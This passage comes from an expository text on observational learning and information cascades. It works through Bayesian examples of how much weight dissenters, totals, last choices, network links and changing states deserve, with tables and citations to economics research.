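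*Observational Learning* also considers a population in which 10 percent of people always choose one option, 10 percent always choose the other, and the rest are rational. If everyone in the present example knows this mix, ten choices of H bring the odds to 17.7, not far below the original 21. An L then lowers them only to 9.9, and it takes four in a row to tip the evidence towards L. The weight of the first L has shrunk from 3.76 to 0.58, because it could easily have come from someone who always chooses L. The ten choices of H keep most of their weight because too few people always choose H to account for all ten.

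### When the dissenter had not seen the others

A dissenter also deserves much less weight if she did not know how many people she was disagreeing with. Suppose the eleventh person could not see any of the earlier choices. She chooses L whenever her signal is below one half, which is three times as likely in state L as in state H. Her L therefore only cuts the odds on H from 21 to 7, so the majority is still probably right. Her agreement would deserve much more weight, because choosing H would raise the odds from 21 to 63, whereas agreement from someone who had watched the others would raise them only to 23.

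Observers often don't know whether someone saw the earlier choices before making her own. If there is a 10 percent chance that the eleventh person did not, the odds are 3.6 to 1 in favour of H after she chooses L. People who have not seen the crowd's choices disagree with them far more often than people who have, so her choice of L raises the chance that she had not seen them from 10 percent to 83 percent.

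The same reasoning applies to a person who saw all the earlier choices but gave them too little weight. If the true odds are R and she acts as if they were Q, her choice of L lowers them to R/(1 + 2Q). In the example, R is 21, so her dissent makes the evidence favor L only if she put the odds above 10 to 1. If she ignored the earlier choices, Q is 1 and the odds fall to 7, the same as when she could not see them.

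The overturning principle still holds when people differ in skill, provided they know how skilled they are. A novice who knows she is a novice will rarely go against ten people, so when she does, she must have seen unusually convincing evidence. But if she mistakes herself for an expert, she will go against them on weak evidence, and observers who know this should discount her choice.

Arieli and colleagues assumed that people judge their own signals correctly but all share the same mistaken view of how good other people's signals are. If that mistake is to underrate others' signals, each person will still think that the evidence favours the latest choice. An outside observer who knows how good the signals really are may disagree, because the crowd's earlier choices were better evidence than the dissenter and those after her think. People who underrate others' signals make worse choices individually,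 but they follow their own signals more often and so reveal more to those behind them. A mild degree of this error improves learning in a long line.

### When the dissenter wants something else

A vegan who walks past a full steakhouse may have no information about the food. People who choose L in either state because they like it have the same effect as those who always choose L in the example above, so observers should treat their choices as noise.

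Tastes can also overlap in part. Mann (2020), in *Collective decision-making by rational agents with differing preferences*, extended his earlier model to cover this. He measured how closely two individuals' tastes agree by a correlation ρ, which is 1 if they value everything alike and 0 if one's preferences say nothing about the other's. He also varied the noise in private information, ε, measured against the typical difference in value between the options. To summarise the result, he compared the weight that the second individual should give the first one's choice with the weight it should give its own information:

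relative social weighting = ρε / √(1 + ε² − ρ²)

This equals 1 when tastes are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It is negative when tastes are opposed, so the second individual should then be less inclined to choose whatever the first one chose.

Mann then calculated what happens after two choices of B followed by one of A. The next individual tends to follow the latest choice if the relative social weighting is above about 0.5, and the majority if it is below. If tastes are identical, the latest choice always outweighs the majority, as in the 2018 model. Otherwise, the correlation between tastes has to be high enough, and the threshold depends on the noise in private information. If the noise is as large as the typical difference between the options (ε = 1), the correlation has to exceed about 0.63 for the latest choice to outweigh the majority. If ε = 0.1, it has to exceed about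 0.985.

A dissenter is more persuasive when people's information is noisy, because her choice is then more likely to reflect different information, which is useful to others. When everyone can see the options clearly, people with the same tastes would nearly always agree, so a different choice probably reflects a different taste.

Mann also considered a population of two equally common, indistinguishable types. Members of the same type have identical tastes, but the tastes of the two types are unrelated. If all the earlier choices agree, an observer can infer that the choosers were probably all of one type, and probably his own type if his private information points the same way. He should then give their choices quite a lot of weight, even when his private information is good. Once somebody chooses differently, he can no longer tell who shares his tastes, and if his private information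 is good, he goes back to relying mostly on it. Dissent in this population "breaks the spell", as Mann puts it, but doesn't lead observers to favor the dissenter's option.

If one type makes up 90 percent of the population, its members can assume that most others have similar preferences, so they should respond strongly to other people's choices, while members of the minority should respond weakly. Two equally rational and well-informed observers can therefore be right to give the same sequence of choices different weights.

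### Choices on a fine scale

All of this assumes that people can only choose between H and L. Suppose instead that each person announces how probable she thinks H is. If everyone so far has reasoned well and reported honestly, the latest announcement reflects all the information behind the earlier ones, so an observer who hears it can ignore the rest.

For example, if the tenth person says H is 95 percent likely and the eleventh says 90 percent, the odds of H have fallen from 19 to 9, so the eleventh person's signal multiplied them by 9/19. Starting from even odds, that signal alone would make H 32 percent likely, which is a moderate hint of L. If she could only choose between the two options, she would have chosen H like everyone before her, and observers would have become slightly more confident in H instead of less.

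People rarely announce probabilities, but other choices can reveal beliefs in a similar way. *Observational Learning* credits Lee with showing in 1993 that a continuous range of actions can reveal people's beliefs perfectly. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that this depends on whether a small change in someone's signal would change what she does. A continuous range of options does not guarantee that it would. Lee also found that wrong cascades can still occur if the range has gaps. Many ranges also stop at a limit. The least a dinner guest can drink is nothing, so a guest who mildly suspects the wine is bad and one who is sure of it may both leave their glasses empty.

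When announcements are made on a fine scale, relying only on the latest one also has a drawback if people make mistakes. If the eleventh person misreads her evidence and says 30 percent, an observer who has forgotten the earlier announcements cannot tell that anything is odd. An observer who remembers that the tenth person said 95 percent can work out that the eleventh would have needed a signal of about 0.02. In the example, signals that low turn up about once in 2,000 times if H is true and once in 23 times if L is true, so the observer has good reason to consider whether she made an error.

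## What changes when you see the totals but not the order?

The download counter on a music site shows how many people chose each song, but not the order in which they chose. Market shares and the number of diners in a restaurant also leave out the order. In the two-signal model, an observer loses nothing by seeing just the totals, because each choice depends only on how far one option leads the other. When signals vary in strength, the same totals can support opposite conclusions, depending on the order. For example, ten choices of H and one of L favour H by 20 to 1 if the L came first, but favour L by 2 to 1 if it came last.

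### Averaging over the possible orders

An observer who sees only the totals has to consider every order that could have produced them. If H and L were equally likely at the start, then

odds of H given the totals = (chance of each order in state H, summed over all the orders) / (the same sum in state L)

An order that was unlikely to occur adds little to either sum.

In the example where signals have density 2s in state H and 2 − 2s in state L, suppose the people in the line could see the order but the observer cannot. Ten H choices and one L choice can occur in eleven orders. The probabilities of these orders add up to 0.136 in state H and 0.0106 in state L, so the odds of H are 12.8 to 1, a belief of 93 percent. A simple average of the observer's beliefs under the eleven orders would be 84 percent, which is too low because the orders are not equally likely. The L came first with probability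 65 percent, second with probability 14 percent, and last with probability only 3 percent, since few signals are strong enough to outweigh ten earlier H choices.

The observer therefore chooses H. He would do better to choose L if the L came last, but this happens so rarely that not knowing the order lowers his accuracy only from 93.7 to 92.8 percent. Not knowing the order can hurt his accuracy much more when the totals are close. Five choices of H followed by five of L favour L by more than 10 to 1, but if he sees only that each option was chosen five times, he has no reason to prefer either.

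### When the minority is more likely to be right

The lone L probably came early because everyone in the example drew signals of similar quality. In *The wisdom of the minority*, Callander and Hörner (2009) showed that the conclusion can reverse when some people are much better informed than others and everyone sees only the totals. It can then be best to ignore one's own information and follow the minority.

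The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains the idea with tourists and locals. Suppose one of the first three diners is a local who knows which restaurant is better and is equally likely to have come first, second or third. The other two are tourists whose tips are almost useless. A tourist who comes first picks almost at random. A tourist who comes second copies the first diner, who may be the local. A tourist who comes third copies the first two if they agree and otherwise picks almost at random, since he cannot tell which of them came first.

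| Place of the local | Chance of a 2–1 split with the local in the minority | Chance of a 2–1 split with the local in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Third | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/12 |

If the local comes first, both tourists copy her, so there is no split. If she comes third and finds both tourists in the wrong restaurant, she eats alone in the right one. A fourth diner who sees a two-to-one split should therefore put the odds that the minority is right at 3 to 1.

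If the fourth diner had seen the order, she would have known for certain which restaurant was better. A tourist is never the first to choose differently from the first diner, so whoever did so, whether second or third, was the local. In every split, the better restaurant is therefore the one the first diner did not choose. With only the totals, the fourth diner goes to the wrong restaurant in a quarter of these cases. By following the minority, she also brings the totals to two each, so the fifth diner can learn nothing from them.

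Callander and Hörner found that it makes sense to follow the minority only if people's information differs enough in quality and the well informed are not too common. In the restaurant example, if tourists' tips have precision p, the odds in favour of the minority are (2 − p)/p. These odds outweigh a contrary tip received by the fourth diner only if p is below two-thirds. At a precision of 0.7, the odds for the minority's choice are 1.9 to 1, but her own tip favours the other restaurant by 2.3 to 1, so she follows her tip.

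To see the effect of numbers, suppose instead that tourists' tips are almost worthless and each diner is independently a local with probability r. The odds in favour of the minority are then 3(1 − r)/(1 + r).

| Share of locals | Chance that the minority of one is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 90% | 14% |

When locals are rare, a split usually means that a local chose correctly after a crowd of tourists had chosen wrongly, but when locals are common, it usually means that a tourist guessed wrongly and two locals arrived after him. The limit of one-half is specific to this small example. Callander and Hörner found that even a lone dissenter can be right when most people are well informed.

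People do not seem to reason this way without practice. In *Wise crowds or wise minorities?*, Brunner and Goeree (2009) gave each subject a small chance of knowing the correct option for certain. Subjects who saw the whole order tended to follow the person just before them, as the theory predicts. Those who saw only totals should have followed the minority, but they tended to follow the majority. The best-fitting model assumed that subjects reason to different depths and tend to make mistakes. If uninformed people sometimes make mistakes, some lone dissenters are uninformed, so the minority deserves less trust than the theory implies.

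### Adding the last choice to the totals

A person who cannot remember a whole sequence may still notice who chose last. *Optimal use of simplified social information in sequential decision-making* (Mann, 2021) compares four strategies in groups of ten: using only the totals, only the last choice, both, or the full order. It uses Mann's 2018 model, in which everyone estimates x, the difference in value between options A and B.

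An individual who sees only totals combines them with its own estimate by the rule

p(x | totals, own estimate) ∝ p(x | own estimate) × Σ P(order | x),

where the sum covers every order that fits the totals. For six choices of A and three of B there are 84. The chance of an order is the product of the chances of its choices, and each of those depends on the totals that the chooser saw at the time. Mann therefore had to solve for the smallest totals first and work upwards. He assumed that everyone in a group used the same strategy and knew that the others did.

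He first asked how well each simple strategy predicts the choices of individuals who know the full order, when the two options are equally good. The last choice alone predicted them better than the totals did, but the totals better matched how many individuals in the group chose A. Groups that used only the last choice agreed less often and split more evenly. The strategy that used both the last choice and the totals came very close to matching the individual choices made with the full order, and it matched the group outcomes almost perfectly.

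In the ten-to-one example, the better choice for an observer with no signal depends only on whether the L came last. If he knows the totals and the last choice, he can therefore choose as he would if he knew the full order, though not with the same confidence.

Mann then placed one individual in a group whose other members all used a different strategy, and compared their rewards. A strategy passes this test if no individual using another strategy can earn more than the group that uses it. When the group used only the totals, an individual that knew the full order earned 0.4 percent more than the others. When the group used the totals and the last choice, that advantage was only 0.03 percent.

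Using the full order takes a lot of learning, because an individual needs a response to every sequence it might meet. Mann gave each strategy a small fixed penalty for each distinct situation.

| Strategy | Situations to learn in a group of ten | When it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Full order | 1,023 | Attention costs nothing |
| Totals and last choice | 91 | Low cost; at medium cost, alongside the last choice only |
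| Totals only | 55 | Never |
| Last choice only | 3 | High cost; at medium cost, alongside totals and last choice |

Following the full order was eliminated by a total penalty for learning all 1,023 situations of only about 0.04 percent of the typical difference in value between the options. Following the totals failed at every penalty because following the last choice alone is simpler and slightly more rewarding when the two strategies compete.

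These results depend on how Mann counted the situations an individual has to learn. An individual that treats A and B symmetrically needs to learn only about half as many. He also didn't test other shortcuts, such as attending to the last two choices. He noted that some animals can't observe the last choice. Ants following a chemical trail, for example, respond to the accumulated deposits of all the ants before them. He advises people who can see both the totals and the latest choices to be wary of an option that many have chosen but few recently.

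The last choice matters much less to someone who sees only a few of the others. Mann (2022), in *Collective decision-making under changing social environments among agents adapted to sparse connectivity*, gave each individual in a group of ten a fixed chance of seeing any other's choice. When that chance was 90 percent, the latest visible choice had a large effect on the best response. At 10 percent its effect was negligible, and individuals needed only the difference between the totals for the two options, which they followed more strongly than individuals who could see nearly everyone. People who have hardly seen one another choose mostly on their own information, so their choices are close to independent evidence, whose order does not matter.

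### Seeing adoptions but not refusals

Totals often cover only one of the options. A doctor may know how many colleagues have prescribed a new drug, but not how many considered it and declined. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck modelled this situation in 2011. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, later reported a laboratory test of the model. People decide in a random order whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees how many others have already invested, but doesn't know how many have declined or their own place in the order.

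If nobody has invested so far, the person deciding may be first, or others may have declined before her. In a group of three, the first person is certain to see no investments. If earlier people follow their own signals, the second sees none with probability 0.3 when the project is good and 0.7 when it is bad. For the third, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.49. Adding the probabilities for the three places gives 1.39 for a good project and 2.19 for a bad one. A favourable signal multiplies the odds of 1.39 to 2.19 by 7/3, which makes them 1.48 to 1 in favour of a good project. The odds fall to 1.03 to 1 in a group of ten and 1.001 to 1 in a group of nineteen. A person with a favourable signal should therefore invest whatever the size of the group, though she gains almost nothing by doing so in a large one.

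A cascade of refusals is impossible. If everyone who saw no investments declined regardless of their own signals, nobody would ever be the first to invest, and people would see no investments whether the project was good or bad. Seeing none would then be no evidence against the project, so each person would do better to follow their own signal.

Cascades of investment do occur. People should ignore an unfavourable signal once they see two investments in a group of three, four in a group of ten, or seven in a group of nineteen. Unlike in the standard model, further investments remain informative after the cascade has begun. In a group of ten, the odds for someone with an unfavourable signal rise from 1.5 at four investments to 12.7 at nine. Good projects tend to reach the threshold earlier, which leaves more time for investments to accumulate, so a higher total is evidence of a good project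 to people who do not know their place in the line.

In theory, hiding the refusals lowers average accuracy only a little, but it shifts the mistakes towards investing in bad projects. With refusals hidden, people in a group of ten should choose correctly 74 percent of the time, with 83 percent investing if the project is good and 35 percent investing if it is bad. Seeing every choice in order, they would average 74 percent if they broke ties by tossing a coin, and 80 percent if they broke ties by following their own signals.

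Cavatorta and colleagues ran the experiment with 195 subjects, mostly undergraduates at University College London. Each subject stated in advance what she would do for every signal and every possible number of investments, because a subject who waited for her turn could have guessed her place from the time that had passed. A computer then drew the order and the signals and worked out the result.

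| | Group of 3 | Group of 10 | Group of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested on a favourable signal after seeing no investments (theory: 100%) | 71% | 46% | 41% |
| Invested on an unfavourable signal at the cascade threshold (theory: 100%) | 86% | 53% | 44% |
| Correct choices in theory | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Correct choices in the experiment | 66% | 61% | 63% |

In the larger groups, most subjects with a favourable signal declined if nobody had invested. They treated the lack of investments as much stronger evidence of a bad project than it was. It was even weaker evidence in the laboratory than in theory, because many of those who declined had favourable signals. In the group of nineteen, a subject with a favourable signal who saw no investments had odds of 1.41 to 1 in favour of a good project, compared with 1.001 to 1 in theory. Subjects also needed to see more investments than the theory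 requires before they ignored an unfavourable signal. In groups of every size, they were right less often than the 70 percent of the time they would have been right by ignoring the totals and following their own signals.

A person who knows roughly when she is deciding can learn more from a lack of investments. If she is probably late and sees few investments, she can infer that many people have declined. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, Herrera and Hörner showed in 2013 that this makes cascades of refusal possible.

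### Not knowing how long the line has been

Monzón and Rapp (2014) studied people who see a sample of past choices and do not know their own place in the line. According to Cavatorta and colleagues, Monzón and Rapp found that this uncertainty does not strongly affect how fast people learn. In a long line, someone who does not know her place can assume she is probably not near the front. Wrong cascades can still last forever.

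Cavatorta and colleagues describe a 2015 model by Larson in which people choose on a continuous scale and see only a summary that mixes old and new choices. People can't separate the early choices from the later ones that the early choices influenced, so even a small share of old choices in the summary can make errors persist.

In *Informative Imitation*, uninformed people can make a run of adoptions more informative by joining it, because nobody can tell how long the run has lasted. Each person sees how many of the last few people adopted a product. People with low costs always adopt. People with high costs should adopt only if the product is good enough, and some of them know whether it is. In equilibrium, the uninformed ones adopt only if everyone they can see has adopted.

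Suppose that half of all people have high costs, one person in five knows whether the product is good, and each person sees the last five choices. If uninformed high-cost people never join a run of adoptions, each person adopts a good product with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.5, so seeing five adoptions multiplies the odds that the product is good by (0.6/0.5)⁵, or about 2.5. If they always join, a run of five adoptions of a good product never ends, and in the long run everyone sees five adoptions. A run on a bad product ends when a high-cost person who knows it is bad arrives, so in the long run only about one person in seven sees five adoptions. Seeing five adoptions therefore multiplies the odds by 7.2.

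People who join without information add no information directly, but they prolong the runs that informed people would not break. If people could see where a run began, they would not need to infer its length this way. Seeing the order of the last five choices would make no difference in this model, because uninformed high-cost people join only when all five are adoptions.

The effect disappears if each person sees only one earlier choice. It can also reverse if people do not know that the product exists until they see somebody adopt it. People who join a run then make others aware of the product, and those with low costs adopt it whether it is good or bad. This makes runs less informative if most people have low costs and few know whether the product is good.

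### Seeing only the person in front

Someone who sees only her immediate predecessor's choice can't tell whether it continued a long run or broke one, so she has to give it the same weight in both cases. A single person with a strong contrary signal can therefore reverse the choices that follow, because the next person can't tell how many earlier choices went the other way.

Çelen and Kariv analysed such a line in a 2004 theoretical paper. In their model, as Cavatorta and colleagues summarise it, beliefs and choices move in cycles. People make the same choice for longer and longer stretches, but each stretch eventually ends in a switch. No herd forms, though someone who watched the line for a while could easily think one had.

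How much accuracy people lose by seeing only the choice of the person in front depends on their signals. In the two-signal model, seeing the first person's choice doesn't make the second person any more likely to be right. The third person therefore gains nothing from seeing the second person's choice, and the same is true for everyone after that. With a precision of 0.7, everyone is right 70 percent of the time, compared with the 75.3 percent that people eventually reach if they can see all the earlier choices.

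With the signals of every strength used earlier, the loss from seeing only the previous person's choice starts out very small. If that person is wrong with probability e, the next is wrong with probability e(1 − e). The first person is wrong 25 percent of the time, the second 18.8 percent and the third 15.2 percent. If the third person had seen both earlier choices in order, she would have been wrong 15.0 percent of the time. The tenth person is wrong 6.9 percent of the time, even though she sees only one choice, because that choice reflects what the ninth person learned from the eighth, and so on back to the first.

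## Does a long line of deciders reach the right answer?

The chance of a mistake kept falling along the line when signals came in every strength, but in the two-signal model it stays at about a quarter, however long the line. The difference comes from how strong a single signal can be. Signals are bounded if there is a limit, short of certainty, on how sure one signal can make anyone, and unbounded if arbitrarily strong signals can occur, however rarely.

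Smith and Sørensen proved that with two states, everyone from some point on chooses correctly if signals are unbounded. If signals are bounded, the line may settle on the wrong option forever. Signals can also be unbounded in only one direction. If they can be arbitrarily strong for H but not for L, only a wrong herd on H can last.

### Why unbounded signals lead to the truth

The proof tracks the public belief. An observer who reasons correctly can't expect her belief to rise or fall on average, because she would already have adjusted it. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must settle toward a single value, so the belief can't swing between 40 and 60 percent forever.

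Suppose the observer's belief settled at 90 percent for H. With unbounded signals, each person would still have some chance of choosing L, and that chance would be higher if L were true. Each choice would therefore give the observer about the same small amount of evidence, and an endless series of choices would reveal whether H or L is true. Her belief would then move away from 90 percent. The same holds for any other value between 0 and 100, so her belief can only settle at 0 or 100 percent.

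The public belief can't settle at certainty in the wrong state either, because correct beliefs match frequencies. Of all the lines in which the public belief reaches 99.9 percent for H, the true state is L in only one in a thousand. By the overturning principle, every choice of L brings the belief in H down to one half or lower. A belief approaching 100 percent can drop that far only finitely many times, so eventually nobody chooses L.

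The last step fails if people sometimes choose by accident, since the accidents continue. But Smith and Sørensen showed that these accidents don't stop the public belief from reaching the truth.

The argument fails earlier when signals are bounded. If no signal can shift the log-odds by more than some amount M, then once the public log-odds exceed M in either direction, no one's signal can change their choice, and the public belief stops moving. That belief is short of certainty, so it is sometimes wrong.

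### Herds in which everyone still uses their signal

Bounded signals do not always produce a cascade. Suppose each signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 1/2 + s in state H and 3/2 − s in state L. The strongest signals have odds of 3 to 1, so nobody can be more than 75 percent sure from a signal alone. If the public odds of H are R, a choice of H raises them to R(7 + 3R)/(1 + 5R). Starting from even odds, a run of H choices has this effect:

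| Choices of H so far | Public odds of H | Chance that the next person chooses L if L is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 34.4% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 2.98 | 0.4% |

The odds approach 3 but never reach it. A cascade would start only at 3, so every person would still choose L if their signal for it were strong enough. Yet after ten choices of H, the chance that anyone later will ever choose L is only about 1 percent, even if H is wrong. Economists call this a limit cascade.

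With the unbounded signals used earlier (density 2s in state H and 2 − 2s in state L), the chance of breaking away from a wrong herd falls much more slowly than in the limit cascade. It is about 1/n after n identical choices. These chances add up to infinity as the line grows, so someone eventually breaks away. In the limit cascade, each chance is about five-eighths of the one before, and their sum stays small.

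In the limit cascade, the public belief always settles at 75 percent for one state or the other, so the herd is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the first person. In *Social Learning Equilibria*, Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues (2018) found that this kind of guarantee extends beyond people choosing once in a line, for example to people who act in groups, talk to their neighbours or revise their choices. Whenever rational people with nearly independent signals end up almost all choosing the same option, that option is right at least as often as the strongest possible signal would be.

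### How slow learning can be

If everyone could see earlier signals, the public log-odds would grow in proportion to the number of people. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues proved that they always grow more slowly when people see only earlier choices, although some signal distributions bring the growth arbitrarily close to proportional.

Learning is very slow with normally distributed signals. Suppose each signal is +1 or −1, depending on the state, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. In a long line, the log-odds of the true state after t people are approximately

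(2√2/σ) × √(ln t).

By this formula, doubling the log-odds that a thousand people produce would take a trillion people. With visible signals, it would take two thousand.

Every such line eventually makes its last mistake, but the average number of people before that happens is infinite because a small share of lines take a very long time. The delay comes from long runs of identical choices that end only when someone gets a rare, strong signal, not from frequent switching. For any signal distribution, the chance of at least n switches falls exponentially with n. If strong signals are common enough, the average number of people before the last mistake is finite.

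Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, instead asked how many wrong choices people make in total. Let F(x) be the overall chance that a signal leaves its holder less than x sure of H, in a setting that treats the two states alike. In the form given in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, their condition is that the expected total is finite exactly when

∫₀¹ 1/F(x) dx is finite.

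The quantity 1/F(x) is the average number of people until a signal that strong arrives, so the integral is large when a confident crowd takes a long time to correct. In the earlier example with unbounded signals, F(x) = x and the integral is infinite. It would be finite if F(x) shrank like the square root of x.

Mistakes can be rare even when their expected total is infinite. When each person in that example sees only the previous person's choice, the expected number of wrong choices is about 5.4 among the first thousand people and 12.3 among the first million. People deciding alone would make 250 mistakes per thousand. Rosenberg and Vieille showed that seeing the whole sequence instead of just the previous choice doesn't change whether the expected total is finite.

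A planner can't make the total finite just by choosing what each person sees, at least for signals whose tails are as regular as these. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* traces this to a conflict between accuracy now and accuracy later. Good information about earlier choices makes a person more likely to be right, but it also makes her rely less on her own signal, so the planner learns less from her choice. The planner could make the total finite if he could dictate how people respond to their signals.

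### Why slow learning can look like none

In the example with unbounded signals, a wrong herd that has lasted for a thousand people has about an even chance of lasting for another thousand. Someone who watched only the first thousand could not tell it from a true cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit this point to a 1996 review by Gale, and add that no data could distinguish signals that are very rarely extremely strong from signals that never are. They therefore regard the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience.

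The theorem guarantees only that the line eventually reaches the right answer, so it is of little use to an observer judging a finite line. That observer needs to know how often strong signals occur in a line of that length. The theorem also assumes that people can get signals without effort or expense. If getting a signal takes even a little effort or money, people eventually stop getting them, and learning stops even if the signals would have been unbounded.

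### More than two states

With three states, even normally distributed signals are not fully unbounded. Suppose a year can be dry (1), moderate (2) or wet (3), and each farmer gets a forecast equal to the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. A very low forecast makes her almost certain of a dry year, and a very high one makes her almost certain of a wet year. But if all three are equally likely at first, no forecast can make her more than about 45 percent sure of a moderate year.

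*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed that whether this matters depends on people's preferences. Suppose one crop is best in dry years and another is best in moderate and wet years. A long line of farmers will then learn which to plant. In a moderate year, nobody can be sure that the year is moderate, but a very high rainfall forecast can make a farmer almost sure that it isn't dry. She will then abandon the dry-weather crop, even if everyone before her planted it.

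Suppose instead that a hardy crop does equally well in any weather, while a delicate one is worth planting only if a moderate year is more than 50 percent likely. The first farmer plants the hardy crop whatever her forecast, and so does everyone after her, even if every year of this kind is moderate.

Kartik and colleagues' condition, excludability, requires that for any two options, a single signal can make someone as sure as you like that the first is better than the second, whatever she believed before, provided she gave every state some chance. The line then learns, because somebody will eventually reject any wrong option, even if she can't identify the right one. With two states, the ability to reject the wrong option is the same as the ability to identify the right one, so earlier work couldn't separate them.

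If excludability fails, the line can go wrong for some pair of options and some starting belief. But adding options may help, as in an example from Chen that carries over to the farmers. Suppose they can also plant rice, which beats the hardy crop in wet years and does badly otherwise. A very high forecast will now always persuade someone to plant rice, so planting the hardy crop always conveys some information. The line then learns, starting from any belief that gives all three states some chance, even though the forecasts are no more accurate than before.

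Chen shows that the starting belief can matter in a case like the one without rice, where one option is best in both outer states. If people consider the outer states equally likely, a run of people choosing that option can lead them into a wrong herd. If they consider one more likely, the same run can make them increasingly sure of that one state. A strong signal for the middle state can then still change someone's mind. In this example, almost every starting belief leads to the right choice unless people ignore their signals from the start.

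### Who sees whom

People often see only some of the earlier choices. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) models people who each see a random selection of their predecessors. If there are two possible states and private signals can be arbitrarily strong, the chance of choosing correctly approaches 100% further down the line, as long as people far down it are almost certain to see someone fairly recent. Seeing just one recent person each can be enough for this. If everyone saw only the first ten people, nobody could do better than someone with eleven private signals.

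The reason is that a person can always copy someone she sees and be right as often as they are. If her own signal is occasionally strong enough to correct that person's choice, she will be right slightly more often, and the person who sees her can improve on this in turn. This is how accuracy kept rising in the line where everyone saw only the person in front.

When signals are bounded, most patterns of observation leave a permanent chance of error, but Acemoglu and colleagues found random patterns in which a long line of deciders still reaches the right answer. The scheme by Peres and colleagues shows how this can happen, because its independent deciders keep adding new evidence even when everyone else has stopped.

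*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by how often the last person is right. It begins with three people whose signals are each right 90 percent of the time. If the second person can't see the first person's choice, the third sees two independent choices, can combine them with her own signal, and is right 97.2 percent of the time. If the second person can see the first person's choice and people with tied evidence always choose L, her accuracy falls to 93.6 percent, because the second person's choice often hides his signal.

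Keeping early deciders from seeing each other's choices is not always best, though. Suppose some signals prove which state is true and the rest are right 70 percent of the time. If the second person sees the first person's choice and chooses differently, he must have proof, and the third person can follow him. If the second person can't see the first person's choice, his disagreement may only reflect a 70 percent signal.

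| Chance that a signal is proof | Third person right if the second can't see the first | Third person right if the second sees the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.8% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 95.1% | 96.3% |

The two arrangements are equally good when about 32 percent of signals are proof. If ordinary signals are right 90 percent of the time, this figure rises to 78 percent, because the independent choices are more reliable. Noguchi and colleagues found the same pattern in longer lines with an odd number of people. The best number of early deciders who choose without seeing anyone else's choice falls as proof becomes more common or ordinary signals become less accurate.

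### When the right answer can change

So far we have assumed that the state stays the same, so an old choice is as informative as a recent one with the same weight. If the state can change, old evidence loses value even when nobody learns anything new.

In the fad example by Bikhchandani and colleagues, where signals are right 90 percent of the time, a 5 percent chance that the right option has changed reverses a cascade at least 9.35 percent of the time. To see where that figure comes from, suppose the cascade began after the first two people adopted. The public belief that adopting is right was then 94.0 percent. Allowing for the possible change, it becomes

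0.95 × 0.940 + 0.05 × 0.060 = 0.896.

This is just below the 90 percent accuracy of a private signal, so the next person follows her own. The cascade reverses if she and the person after her both have unfavourable signals, which has a probability of

0.896 × 0.1² + 0.104 × 0.9² = 0.0935.

The line may also waver before it settles, which brings the total chance of a reversal to about 10.3 percent.

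The result depends on accurate signals. If each signal is right only 70 percent of the time, the same possibility of change lowers the public belief from 75.3 to 72.8 percent, which is still above 70 percent, so the cascade continues.

A cascade does not last if the right answer can keep changing. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, assumed that the right answer switches between two options with probability ε after every decision. If b is the public belief that one option is right before a possible switch, that belief becomes (1 − ε)b + ε(1 − b) afterwards. Each possible switch moves the belief closer to 50 percent, so every cascade eventually ends, even without new information.

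Suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time, the state switches with probability 5 percent after each decision, and the first two people adopt.

| Person | Public belief that adopting is right | Uses own signal? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.0% | Yes |
| Second | 68.0% | Yes |
| Third | 79.9% | No |
| Fourth | 76.9% | No |
| Fifth | 74.2% | No |
| Sixth | 71.8% | No |
| Seventh | 69.6% | Yes |

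If the seventh person also adopts, the next five people ignore their signals, which is the longest any cascade can last with these numbers. If the state switches with probability 1 percent, the maximum is 26. Cascades last longer when the state is more stable and when signals are less accurate, because the public belief then takes longer to fall to the level of a single signal.

If the state changes often enough, there are no cascades at all. Moscarini and colleagues showed that a cascade on one option can arise only if ε is below p(1 − p), where p is the precision of each signal. At a precision of 0.7, this limit is 21 percent. (If the state switches almost every time, people can fall into a different kind of cascade, in which they alternate between the options whatever their signals.)

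The weight an observer should give an old choice depends on how many times the right answer could have changed since. If the observer has seen nothing else, the weight of a first adoption falls from 0.847 to 0.28 after ten chances of change, each with a probability of 5 percent. Later adoptions in a cascade do not restore that weight, so a practice that everyone followed yesterday may rest on much older evidence.

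People may keep a practice after it has stopped being the best one, but they can also abandon a good one because of a few misleading signals. Huang (2024) found that in a constantly changing world, people's choices change more often in the long run than the right choice does. So a change in what people choose does not prove that the right choice has changed.

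## What if each person's information resembles that of the person before?

Even when the right answer could change, each person's signal was independent of earlier signals, given the right answer. Awaya and Krishna doubt that this holds for investors with shared sources. In their model, people choose in order and the right answer stays fixed, but each signal tends to resemble the one before, even given the right answer. Persistence is the strength of this resemblance. They found that greater persistence does not always make a wrong herd more likely or people's choices more alike, though it might seem obvious that it should do both.

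The main example has two states, H and L, and two options with the same names. Before anyone chooses, the probability of H is 0.6. Each person gets a signal for H or L that is correct with probability 0.7, and anyone whose evidence is tied chooses H. If signals don't persist from one person to the next, this is the two-signal model with a slight lean towards H.

### Sharing a source with the person before

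Suppose each person has probability c of sharing the source of the person just before, and so getting the same signal. Otherwise she gets a fresh signal, which is right with probability p, here 0.7. The chance of sharing is the same in both states. Two people k places apart have the same source with probability cᵏ, so the resemblance fades with distance. If c is 0.77, people ten places apart share a source only 7 percent of the time.

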